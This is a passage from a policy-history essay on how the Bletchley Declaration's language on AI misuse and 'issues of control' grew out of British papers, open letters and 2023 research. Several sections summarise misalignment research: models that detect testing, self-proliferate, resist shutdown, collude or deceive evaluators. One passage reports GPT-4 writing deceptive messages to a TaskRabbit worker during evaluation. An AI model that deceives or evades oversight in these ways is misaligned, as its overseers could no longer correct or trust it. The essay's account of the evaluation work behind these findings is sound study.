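The first two rows come from a single paragraph, in which the government observed that not all AI risks are deliberate. Like the Declaration, the paragraph covers harm by bad actors first and then unintended harm, and both texts use "unintended" near a form of the word "control". The overlap is mostly in structure, with a little shared wording, and is greater than for any of the 2017 principles.

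The phrases have different meanings in the white paper, however. "Controls" are safeguards that an organisation puts in place to ensure responsible use, much like the "control measures" of Asilomar's principle 22. The last two rows come from the government's definition of AI, which is based on two traits. "Adaptivity" means that a system learns patterns its programmers did not foresee, and "autonomy" means that it can act without a person directing each step. The worry there was about legal responsibility, which is hard to establish if a system gives bad medical advice and nobody can explain why. An official drafting the Declaration could have applied these familiar phrases to a much greater danger, but the pairing of misuse and accident had been common since at least 2019.

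The government named the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as a source for its five principles. It gave no source for the line on existential risk, and neither that line nor the 2021 passage on AGI mentions Asilomar.

### British official wording by March 2023

By the end of March 2023, "artificial general intelligence", "existential risks" and "human-aligned" had all appeared in British government papers. The government had recognised since 2021 that a powerful system might not share human aims. It had also separated deliberate from unintended harm and acknowledged that AI systems can be hard to predict. In the white paper, it wrote that researchers had not agreed on how much foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) can do. At Bletchley, the governments would give much the same reason for concern about frontier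 models.

The government had not yet linked existential risk to foundation models. It associated that risk with AGI, which did not exist, and discussed foundation models mainly as a question of who should be accountable for them. Neither passage on AGI moves from "serious" to "catastrophic" harm or contains the phrase "issues of control". The word "frontier" appears in the white paper in the phrase "frontier researchers", part of a list of people the government wanted to consult. It described people at the leading edge of science, not a class of dangerous models.

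The Declaration's drafters would therefore have had to replace "existential" with the weaker "catastrophic" and attribute the danger to the most capable models of the day rather than to a hypothetical machine. Concern about AI was already growing before the consultation on the white paper ended. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, welcomed the white paper in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) but told the science department that "a lot has happened in the world of AI since March", including "heightened concern around societal-scale risks".

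## Open letters and research papers on extreme AI risk, March to August 2023

On 22 March 2023, a week before the British white paper, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories were worried about the models already on sale and their successors, whereas the British government linked existential risk to artificial general intelligence. Over the next four months, researchers, company heads and the White House published further texts on the dangers of advanced models. All of them were public well before 16 October, by which time a draft of the Bletchley Declaration existed.

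### The pause letter and loss of control

Kahn (2023), the AI editor of Fortune, reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The Future of Life Institute now puts the total at 31,810.

The Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories wrote that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". The word "profound" also appears in their quotation from principle 20 of the Asilomar principles, which they called "widely-endorsed". They said that the planning this principle demands was not happening. They applied the word "catastrophic" to other technologies that society had already halted. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that it may at some point be important to get independent review before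 training future systems, and replied, "That point is now."

The Future of Life Institute's open letter used "control" in three ways. It described the competition between laboratories as an "out-of-control race" and the systems they were building as "digital minds" that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It also asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

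That question is about losing control of society, not of a machine. The questions before it concern propaganda, the automation of jobs, and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A society could be flooded with propaganda and lose most of its jobs even if every AI system worked as its owner intended. The governments at Bletchley meant control over AI models, so the letter's phrase "loss of control" matches the declaration less closely than it seems to.

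The letter's description of minds that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" is closer to the Declaration's wording. In two consecutive sentences, the governments mentioned issues of control, capabilities that "are not fully understood" and the difficulty of predicting them. But the white paper uses nearly the same three verbs where it describes AI outputs that can be "difficult to explain, predict, or control", and because it is so long, officials had probably finished it before the letter appeared. The two groups may therefore have chosen these verbs independently within a week of each other, so the similar wording does not show that the Declaration drew on the letter.

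### Extreme risk: what a model can do and what it tends to do

In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed that developers test their models for the ability and the tendency to cause very large-scale harm. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind in London, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The other eight came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Alignment Research Center and universities in Oxford, Cambridge, Toronto and Montreal. Several had already contributed to the debate. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano had been at Asilomar, Shahar Avin had co-written *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and Allan Dafoe had co-written the 2019 essay on accidents, misuse and structure.

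Shevlane and colleagues called a risk "extreme" if the harm would be extremely large, "even relative to the scale of deployment". This excludes harm that is large only because a product has many users. They suggested judging the scale by damage or by disruption of the social and political order. The damage would be on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental loss. The disruption could be a war between states, a marked decline in public debate, or the "widespread disempowerment" of publics and governments. This threshold is far below extinction, since a single earthquake can kill tens of thousands of people. The governments at Bletchley set no such threshold for "catastrophic".

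The proposal's central distinction is between a model's capability to cause extreme harm and its propensity to do so. The researchers used "dangerous capability" to mean a skill that could enable severe harm, such as designing a pathogen. Whether a model would use such a skill against people's wishes is a matter of propensity, which they also called alignment. A model can have either one without the other. A highly skilled and perfectly obedient model is dangerous if a terrorist uses it, while a model that resists being switched off can do little damage if it has no skill at evading its operators.

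"Model evaluation for extreme risks" listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, situational awareness and self-proliferation. A model with situational awareness can tell whether people are testing it or using it for real. A self-proliferating model can escape from its developer's computers, earn money and pay for computers to run more AI systems. Most of the nine would help a human attacker, but situational awareness would mainly help a misaligned system avoid human oversight.

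Tests for propensity check whether a model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists shutdown or can be induced to collude with other AI systems against people. Shevlane and colleagues expected these tests to be harder than tests for capabilities. A model's answers may indicate no objection to being shut down, yet it may act differently when it has a real chance to prevent shutdown. A model with situational awareness could also behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommended, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment.

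Some of this testing had already begun. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. During the GPT-4 tests, the evaluators had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. Researchers at Google DeepMind were developing a game in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

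This division of risks explains why the governments at Bletchley paired misuse with "issues of control relating to alignment" rather than with accident, which was its usual counterpart by 2019. Shevlane and colleagues had made much the same change in May. They wrote of risks from "the misuse or misalignment of general-purpose models" and left out harm that arises because a model is bad at its job. They explained that people could "intentionally misuse" a model's capabilities, and that failures of alignment could lead AI systems to apply those capabilities harmfully "even without deliberate misuse". The declaration lists the two risks in the same order.

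The researchers expected that, in the near term, the risks would be concentrated at the "frontier". They loosely defined a frontier model as one that comes close to or exceeds the average capabilities of the most capable existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Such models are a concern because more capable models offer more ways to cause harm and researchers understand novel models less well.

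### The one-sentence statement on extinction

On 30 May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), leading scientists and company heads declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority for the whole world, like pandemics, nuclear war and other "societal-scale risks". Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, signed the statement, as did Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

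The organisers kept the sentence short for a tactical reason. In a preamble more than twice as long, quoted by the German broadcaster DW in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that it can be difficult to voice concerns about "some of AI's most severe risks". In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted online the same day, they said they hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can hold without seeming eccentric. They also noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed, but none from Meta.

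The one-sentence statement's brevity helped it attract signatures but left little for a drafter to borrow. It did not mention misuse, control, alignment or any particular kind of model, and the governments at Bletchley avoided its key word, "extinction". Its rarest expression, "societal-scale risks", did not reach the declaration either. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience used that expression in its evidence to the British science department on the white paper, and may have been echoing the statement.

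### Frontier AI and dangerous capabilities

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave "frontier" a different meaning, defining frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that might have "dangerous capabilities" great enough to severely threaten "public safety and global security". Two months later, the UK taskforce explained its new name in nearly the same terms.

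The paper has 24 authors, seven of whom had worked on the May paper. Eight worked at AI developers: four at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, and one each at Microsoft and Cohere For AI, the research arm of a Canadian company. Another did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Four others, including the lead author, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Others worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, American and Canadian universities and think tanks, and the law firm Akin Gump. Not every author endorsed every claim, according to a note in the paper.

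They measured severity by "significant physical harm or the disruption of key societal functions on a global scale", through "intentional misuse or accident". They did not draw an exact line, but they gave four examples of capabilities that might cross it:

- helping a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader
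- offensive cyber capabilities "that could cause catastrophic harm"
- evading human control through deception and obfuscation

In the fourth paragraph of the declaration, the governments discussed the same subjects, naming only biotechnology, cybersecurity, disinformation and issues of control.

Their case for regulation starts from what they called the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. As developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the model's overall error falls smoothly, but particular skills may improve less evenly. In some tests, language models made little progress at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi until they reached a certain size, when their scores rose sharply. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, so a dangerous skill may go unnoticed before release.

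Models may also gain new skills after release. Users discovered that language models solve more problems if told to reason step by step. A customer can train a model further on specialised data, or connect it to a search engine or other tools. Failures can stay hidden too. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

Unexpected capabilities are a problem for regulators because most rules for AI apply to particular uses, such as policing or running critical infrastructure. These rules do not address a dangerous capability that even the developer has missed, and safeguards against known dangers may not stop it either. By the time someone discovers the capability, many people may already have the model. In February 2023, Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week people had posted its weights,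 the numbers set during training, on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted governments to intervene during development, before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. For the same reason, their definition covers models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, including those in which nobody has found any.

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues disputed the premise in an April 2023 paper, arguing that the sudden jumps are largely a product of how people measure capabilities. If a test gives credit only for an exactly right answer, a model that gets steadily closer will score nothing for a long time and then appear to leap. A test with partial credit would show a gradual rise. Anderljung and colleagues replied that exact success is often what matters, because a self-driving car either crashes or does not. They added that nobody knows in advance which partial measure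 will predict the final result, and called for research to produce better forecasts. The governments at Bletchley did not need to take a side, since capabilities are "hard to predict" on either view.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and also to assess their "controllability", which they defined as the extent to which a model "reliably does what its user or developer intends". This is probably the closest counterpart in the 2023 research to the declaration's phrase about control and human intent. Under this broad definition, a model is less than fully controllable if it makes up facts or produces toxic text by mistake, and also if it deceives its evaluators to escape oversight. The declaration's "issues of control" is similarly broad, whereas "loss of control" would fit only the extreme cases.

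They recommended far stronger measures than the governments adopted at Bletchley, including reporting duties, regulators with enforcement powers and possibly licences to deploy or even develop frontier models. They also acknowledged that rules informed by industry experts may favour the industry, a danger that also applies to definitions.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote partly for British officials. They cited the white paper several times, suggested that a regulator could grade severity on a scale like the one in Britain's National Risk Register, and named the United States and the United Kingdom as "natural leaders" in carrying out their proposals.

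### The White House commitments

On 21 July, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Like the declaration, the commitments were a political agreement without penalties.

The opening of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is much milder than the research papers. The White House writes that AI offers "enormous promise and great risk", that the country must protect its society, economy and national security against "potential risks", and that the companies have "a profound obligation to behave responsibly" and to ensure that their products are safe. The commitments themselves are more specific. The companies agreed to test for biological and cyber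 dangers and for a model's ability to copy itself, and to share information about dangerous capabilities. Where the commitments concern particular models, they cover only those more powerful than the current industry frontier. The declaration also defines its subject by comparison with existing models, but it includes models that only equal the best of their day.

The strong duty on developers resembles the "particularly strong responsibility" in the declaration's seventh paragraph. Shevlane and colleagues had written in May that frontier developers have "a special responsibility" to support work on evaluations. They wanted developers to report the results to outsiders, much as the governments asked for openness about plans to monitor potentially harmful capabilities. The May paper and the declaration also present these ideas in the same order, from responsibility to testing to disclosure.

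### The research papers and the declaration compared

The two research papers have far more in common with the declaration than the open letters or the White House commitments do. The table compares their wording with the text the UK Government published on 1 November.

| Bletchley Declaration | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models" | "highly capable, general-purpose models" | "highly capable foundation models" |
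| "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" | "could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities" |
| "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" | "misuse or misalignment" | "intentional misuse or accident" |
| "alignment with human intent" | assurance that the model "will behave as intended" | "reliably does what its user or developer intends" |
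| "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict" | "hard-to-forecast capabilities"; novel models "less well-understood" | "unpredictable" and "difficult to fully understand" |
| "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "extreme harm" | "severe risks"; "catastrophic harm" from cyber capabilities |

For general-purpose models, the declaration's definition of the frontier follows the May paper's. Both compare a model with the best in existence, and both include models that only match the best or come close. They also share the terms "highly capable" and "general-purpose". The governments dropped the paper's condition that a frontier model must be new in some way, so their definition includes an exact copy of the best existing model, which the paper's excludes.

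The July definition depends on whether a model is dangerous, a test the governments did not apply to general-purpose models. They did apply something like it to narrow AI, which counts if it "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". "Could exhibit" resembles the July wording, but Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left narrow models out. They argued that someone who builds a tool for finding toxic molecules can foresee the harm, so more targeted rules are better. They also avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the European Union was using it in its draft AI Act. The governments included narrow AI and used the term "general-purpose AI", so they did not simply adopt the July definition. Negotiators removed the word "dangerous" from the communiqué before the summit.

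However, a change of definition did not require a new source. Some of the July paper's authors preferred to define frontier AI as work that pushes the limits of what models can do, so a regulator wouldn't first have to judge whether a model is dangerous. That definition is close to the May definition and to the one the governments chose. It was probably also easier for 28 countries to sign, because they didn't have to agree on which models were dangerous.

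On the sources of risk, the shared wording "intentional misuse or" is just three common words. Anderljung and colleagues also released a revised version of their paper on 7 November, after the summit, so such a short match is weak evidence of what a drafter could have read in July. The shared structure is better evidence. The governments put misuse first, as both papers do, followed by a failure that nobody intends. They described that failure in terms of control and intent, as Anderljung and colleagues described controllability in July. Neither paper contains the full phrase "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

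The Declaration's explanation for the risks is also close to the one in the papers. Shevlane and colleagues treated poor understanding and unforeseen capabilities as central to the danger of frontier models, and Anderljung and colleagues mentioned both in one sentence. The governments also combined them, giving poor understanding as the reason capabilities are hard to predict. Here the texts share "fully" and a form of "understand" as well as the idea, though the white paper and the pause letter show that the idea was widespread.

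Seven people worked on both papers, and the second paper cites the first, so the two are not independent sources. A feature that appears in both may have come from a single conversation. A drafter of the declaration also could have picked up the researchers' terms without reading either paper, because the British government had begun to use them in its own documents by September.

Neither paper cites the Asilomar principles, although the July paper, by Anderljung and colleagues, lists 286 references. Both cite the 2019 essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe. The May paper also cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and the July paper cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Stuart Russell's book on the problem of control, *Human Compatible* (2019). If ideas discussed at Asilomar reached the declaration through these papers, they came through later research and people who had attended,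 such as Bengio and Christiano.

Neither paper moves from "serious" to "catastrophic" harm as the Declaration does. Shevlane and colleagues preferred "extreme" and introduced the word "catastrophe" by citing a 2022 survey in which 36% of researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Anderljung and colleagues usually wrote "severe" and kept "catastrophic harm" for cyberattacks. The governments used that phrase for harm of any kind from the most capable models, whether intended or not.

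## The UK taskforce and the summit's scope paper, April to September 2023

While researchers were publishing their papers on extreme risks from AI models, the British government set up a taskforce on the same kind of model and began planning the Bletchley summit. In April 2023 the government described these models mainly as a source of economic growth. By 25 September it had divided their dangers into misuse and loss of control, much as the governments at Bletchley did five weeks later.

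### From growth to safety, April to June

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the aim was to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities in foundation models, spread their use across the economy and start pilot projects in public services within six months. Ministers stressed safety, but mostly as a way to win trust. Donelan said safe and reliable systems would give businesses and the public the confidence to adopt the technology. The announcement does not mention catastrophe or loss of control, although the Future of Life Institute had published its pause letter a month earlier.

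On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". In the March white paper, the government had tied existential risk to artificial general intelligence and treated it as improbable. The joint statement does neither. Like the declaration's "serious, even catastrophic", its list moves from familiar harms to the worst one, but it uses the word "existential", which the governments later kept out of the declaration.

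The three company heads were Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. All three had been at Asilomar in 2017, and six days after meeting Sunak they signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, so "existential threats" may have been their phrase rather than his. The statement about the meeting with Sunak commits the participants to little, since it reports only that they discussed such threats.

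Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was advising Sunak on the taskforce, was blunter. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reports that he told TalkTV that in two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans". He warned that without global regulation there could be "very powerful" systems that people would struggle to control, and he found even the short-term risks, including cyber and biological weapons, "pretty scary". His remarks covered both of the risks that were later paired, but he seems to have been separating nearer dangers from more distant ones, not dividing all the risks into two categories.

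Ian Hogarth, an investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, became the taskforce's chair on 18 June. In the UK government's press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers made safety research "a key focus" for the months before the summit, and Hogarth described AI safety as under-resourced. The release refers to "the risks surrounding AI" without specifying any. The taskforce's priorities had changed, but ministers had not yet settled on how to describe the danger.

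### Objectives and a new name, early September

On 4 September the government published five objectives for the summit:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action
- a process for international collaboration on safety
- measures that individual organisations should take
- areas for joint research, including how to evaluate models and set new standards
- a demonstration of how safe AI could do good around the world

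The UK government announced that the summit would focus on risks that the most powerful systems create or make much worse, particularly those associated with their "potentially dangerous capabilities". "Dangerous capabilities" was the central term in the May and July research papers. The announcement gave one example, wider access to information that could undermine biosecurity, which is a case of misuse, and did not mention control. A ministerial statement of 19 September, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), repeats the objectives and the biosecurity example but does not mention dangerous capabilities.

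On 7 September, the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. UKTN (2023), a technology news site, quoted the accompanying definition of frontier AI, which Nerlich traced to a July post from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In its first progress report, which Hogarth wrote largely in the first person, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explained the risks with two examples. A system that approached human ability at writing software could increase cyber threats, and one that got better at modelling biology could increase biological threats.

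The word "catastrophic" occurs once in the progress report, where Hogarth introduced a new partner, ARC Evals, as a non-profit that assesses "catastrophic risks from frontier AI systems". The adjective probably came from ARC Evals, which described its own work in similar terms. The British government had now published "catastrophic" and "frontier AI" in one phrase, eight weeks before the declaration, though only to describe another organisation's work.

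The report comes closest to discussing loss of control in the same entry, where Hogarth noted that ARC Evals had tested models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to copy themselves and cope with obstacles without human help. But he did not present this as one of two main risks. In the second report, published on 30 October, Hogarth (2023) listed "deceptive behaviour" among the subjects his partner organisations covered. The Frontier AI Taskforce again used cyber and biological threats to explain why more capable systems were riskier.

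Hogarth's first report also shows that when he arrived in June, the science department employed only one researcher on frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted his doctorate to join in April. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience and included people from DeepMind, Microsoft, the Center for AI Safety and other research groups. Because the department started with so little expertise, it was likely to take its technical vocabulary from outside.

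### Dowden's speech at the United Nations

In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly* (2023), given on 22 September, Dowden reported a common view that the makers of frontier AI do not know how it works and "cannot predict what it will - or will not - do". He said the principal risks "will therefore come from misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives".

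The governments at Bletchley made nearly the same argument as Dowden. They put misuse first, then described the other source of risk in terms of alignment with what humans want. They ended by blaming the risks on poor understanding and unpredictability, whereas Dowden had begun with that explanation. His phrase "misalignment with human objectives" is closer in form to the declaration's "alignment with human intent" than any wording in the white paper is.

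Later in the speech, Dowden listed the "most serious possible risks" that Britain wanted to examine at the summit: threats to biosecurity, cyberattacks and "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves". He then quoted the statement on extinction in full to answer anyone who thought this was science fiction. He used "catastrophic" twice, both times about the weather rather than AI.

### The scope paper

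Three days later the UK government published the scope paper, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*. The paper defines frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that can do many different kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It sets out two categories of risk. Misuse risks arise, for example, where new AI capabilities help a bad actor to carry out biological or cyber attacks, develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems. Loss of control risks could come from advanced systems that the government would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions".

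Of the four texts, the scope paper had this definition first, since it predates the October draft, the discussion paper and the declaration. The government edited it later. The paper's web page, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has a log of updates up to 31 October, and the current file includes one of these updates, a new date for an online question session. The other additions in the log are a list of attendees and a summary of consultations. Nothing in the log suggests that anyone changed the definition or the two categories after September.

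| Scope paper, 25 September 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|
| "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | the same words |
| "specific narrow AI which can hold potentially dangerous capabilities" | "specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| "misuse risks" | "intentional misuse" |
| "loss of control risks" | "unintended issues of control" |
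| "aligned with our values and intentions" | "alignment with human intent" |
| harms "deliberate or accidental" | harm "either deliberate or unintentional" |
| capabilities "very difficult to predict" | capabilities "hard to predict" |
| "significant harm, including the loss of life" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |

The scope paper is closer to the Declaration than any earlier text. The definition in the two documents has the strongest kind of shared wording. The pair of risks has the same structure and some of the same wording. Both documents put misuse first and control second, and both connect alignment and human intention to control rather than misuse. The research papers of May and July contain most of these elements, but neither calls the second risk "control".

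The changes are small, and they all make the second risk milder or easier to agree on. The draft of 16 October, as quoted by Fortune (2023), already had the softer noun "issues", in the phrase "intentional misuse or issues of control". The phrase "our values" also disappeared. Readers would understand "our" in a British paper, but a text for China, Saudi Arabia and the United States to sign would have had to specify whose values it meant.

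The scope paper gives several examples of misuse but none of loss of control, and the declaration keeps this imbalance. The paper's sentence on control is also imprecise. Read literally, it places the risk in systems that people would like to align, and readers must infer that the danger is failing to align them. The declaration's phrase "relating to alignment" is just as vague.

The scope paper does not contain the word "catastrophic". Its strongest statements about harm are a reference to loss of life, which it applies only to misuse, and an opening remark about risks that "could threaten global stability". So it can be a source for the declaration's phrase about control, but not for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

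The UK government also explained that it was leaving out misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation because it thought other international forums and national policy could handle these wider societal risks better. The governments at Bletchley only partly followed this scope, since their declaration mentions disinformation in the same paragraph as misuse and control.

The government was unusually open about its sources, though it did not name them. It wrote that its definition of frontier AI "builds on" existing ones "used by various civil society and corporate actors". Shevlane and colleagues, who worked at AI companies and non-profit institutes, fit that description, and their May definition also covered models that come close to the best in existence. GO-Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* refers to the government's wording as "the Government's chosen definition". Officials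 did have a choice, because eighteen days before the scope paper the taskforce had defined frontier AI by its danger to public safety. The scope paper discussed danger in the text around the definition instead.

### Whether the pair was new to British policy

The scope paper appears to be the first of the government's published texts on AI to organise the subject around misuse and loss of control. The white paper covers deliberate and unintended harm in only one of its many paragraphs. The taskforce announcements of April and June do not classify risks, and the summit objectives of 4 September give only one example.

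Dowden's speech is the only other serious candidate for the source of the scope paper's two categories. He listed bioweapons, cyberattacks and lost control, which match the contents of the two categories in the same order, but he didn't name the categories in that list. Where he did name categories, he gave three: misuse, misadventure and misalignment. "Misadventure" seems to mean accident, so he had kept the older pair of misuse and accident and added misalignment. The government left accidents out of its two categories, which narrowed the summit's focus much as Shevlane and colleagues had narrowed theirs in May.

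Three days is too short a gap to show that the speech influenced the paper. Officials had probably almost finished the paper when Dowden spoke, and his speechwriters may have seen it. The claim that the scope paper came first is therefore based on how the paper uses the pair. The claim covers only what the government published, since an internal briefing could easily be older.

Clifford, one of the people responsible for the summit, later described misuse and control as a classification of risks. On 8 November 2023, a week after the summit, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked him about President Biden's new executive order on AI. He replied that on safety, for the categories "misuse and issues of control", the Americans had "a very similar vocabulary or taxonomy of risks" (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

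Clifford also told the committee that by safety he meant two things: what powerful systems can do and who has access to them, and how far their actions "align with the intentions of the user". The second is very close to "alignment with human intent" and does not mention "values". He was speaking after the negotiations, however, so he may have been paraphrasing the declaration rather than revealing what its drafters had in mind.

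### The advisers and the summit's two representatives

The taskforce announced seven members of its advisory board on 7 September. One of them, Clifford, was also one of the two representatives Sunak had appointed to prepare the summit. The other representative, Jonathan Black, was a civil servant on leave with a fellowship at the Blavatnik School of Government in Oxford.

| Person | Position in September 2023 | Known link with Asilomar |
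|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | AI researcher in Montreal; adviser | attended and signed |
| Paul Christiano | co-founder of the Alignment Research Center; adviser | attended |
| Matt Collins | deputy national security adviser; adviser | none |
| Anne Keast-Butler | director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency; adviser | none |
| Alex van Someren | chief scientific adviser for national security; adviser | none |
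| Helen Stokes-Lampard | family doctor and medical leader; adviser | none |
| Matt Clifford | chair of ARIA, a state research funding agency; vice-chair of the board and summit representative | none |
| Jonathan Black | summit representative | none |

Bengio is the only one of the eight listed among the notable signatories in the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. Such a list favours famous people, and 5,720 people signed, so "none" in the table means only that no link is known. The entry also lists Tabitha Goldstaub, a British technology entrepreneur who chaired the AI Council when it wrote its roadmap. Her signature directly links the principles to official British advice, but the roadmap's contents show little attention to extreme risk, so signing evidently did not ensure that someone would press the subject on government.

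The taskforce had stronger personal links to the research of 2023. Bengio and Christiano were among the 21 people who wrote the May paper on extreme risks, which paired misuse with misalignment. Divya Siddarth, who worked on both the May and July papers, was due to join the taskforce on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how to govern new technology. ARC Evals was part of Christiano's organisation. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement in May, also became a taskforce partner.

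National security had as many seats on the board as AI research and medicine combined. Collins, Keast-Butler and van Someren were presumably there because of the threats the taskforce kept using as examples, cyberattacks and biological weapons. An official could have arrived at "misuse and loss of control" just by listening to these three on misuse and to Bengio and Christiano on loss of control.

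### The dispute over effective altruism

Some journalists and academics saw these appointments as evidence of capture by effective altruism, a movement that began in Oxford with the question of how to do the most good with charitable money. Part of the movement later turned to long-term dangers such as human extinction through AI. Laurie Clarke set out the case against its influence in *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* (Politico, 14 September 2023).

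Much of Clarke's evidence is about money. She reported that donors in the movement had funded three of the taskforce's first four partner organisations. Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement, had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.5 million to the Alignment Research Center. It had also awarded $1 million to David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who called himself "EA-adjacent" and was helping the taskforce plan its research. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and in the safety company Conjecture. The government had said when it appointed him that he would sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or tools to make them safe.

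Clarke also looked at how people and papers reached government. Clifford had told an effective altruism conference in London in June that people who cared about AI safety should consider joining government, because each side knew too little about the other. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was arranging to spend one day a week at the science department before the summit. According to a memo from the centre, the centre had presented the July paper on frontier AI regulation at 10 Downing Street to an audience including Sunak's AI advisers and senior officials from the science department.

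The Downing Street presentation is the most useful evidence for tracing the language, because it shows that a particular text was presented to particular officials. Whittlestone had co-written that paper as well as the one from May. The presentation would explain how the taskforce got its definition of frontier AI, but the government moved away from that definition in the scope paper, which came out eleven days after Clarke's article. Clarke's evidence is about who was influencing the agenda, and the pairing of misuse and loss of control was not yet public when she wrote.

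Critics told Clarke that this influence had drawbacks. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute called the focus on existential risk "a really dangerous distraction" from the harms of existing systems. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, who was himself worried about extreme risk, thought the movement had become subservient to AI companies. Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said he had argued against a push to place people from institutes like his in policy jobs.

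Those criticised disputed much of this. A government spokesperson denied that the movement had such influence on AI policy and said Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". Michael Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that people in the movement had warned about AI before today's AI companies existed, and that many of its grantees now supported strong regulation against the industry's wishes. Whittlestone said she shared the worry about company influence and had asked for more independent experts at the summit. Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist at the Cambridge centre, pointed out that institutes like his had been petitioning the government for years. He doubted that they had got any better at it and said, "I just think the world's gotten worse."

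Belfield's explanation deserves weight, because any government might have reacted to the events of that spring, whoever was advising it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and eleven weeks later the heads of the leading laboratories were warning of extinction. Clarke shows convincingly that people who worried about extreme risk had access to ministers and officials, but she is less convincing on their motives. She writes that effective altruists broadly want superintelligent AI at all costs, yet she also links the movement to the Future of Life Institute, which had asked every laboratory to stop training its largest models.

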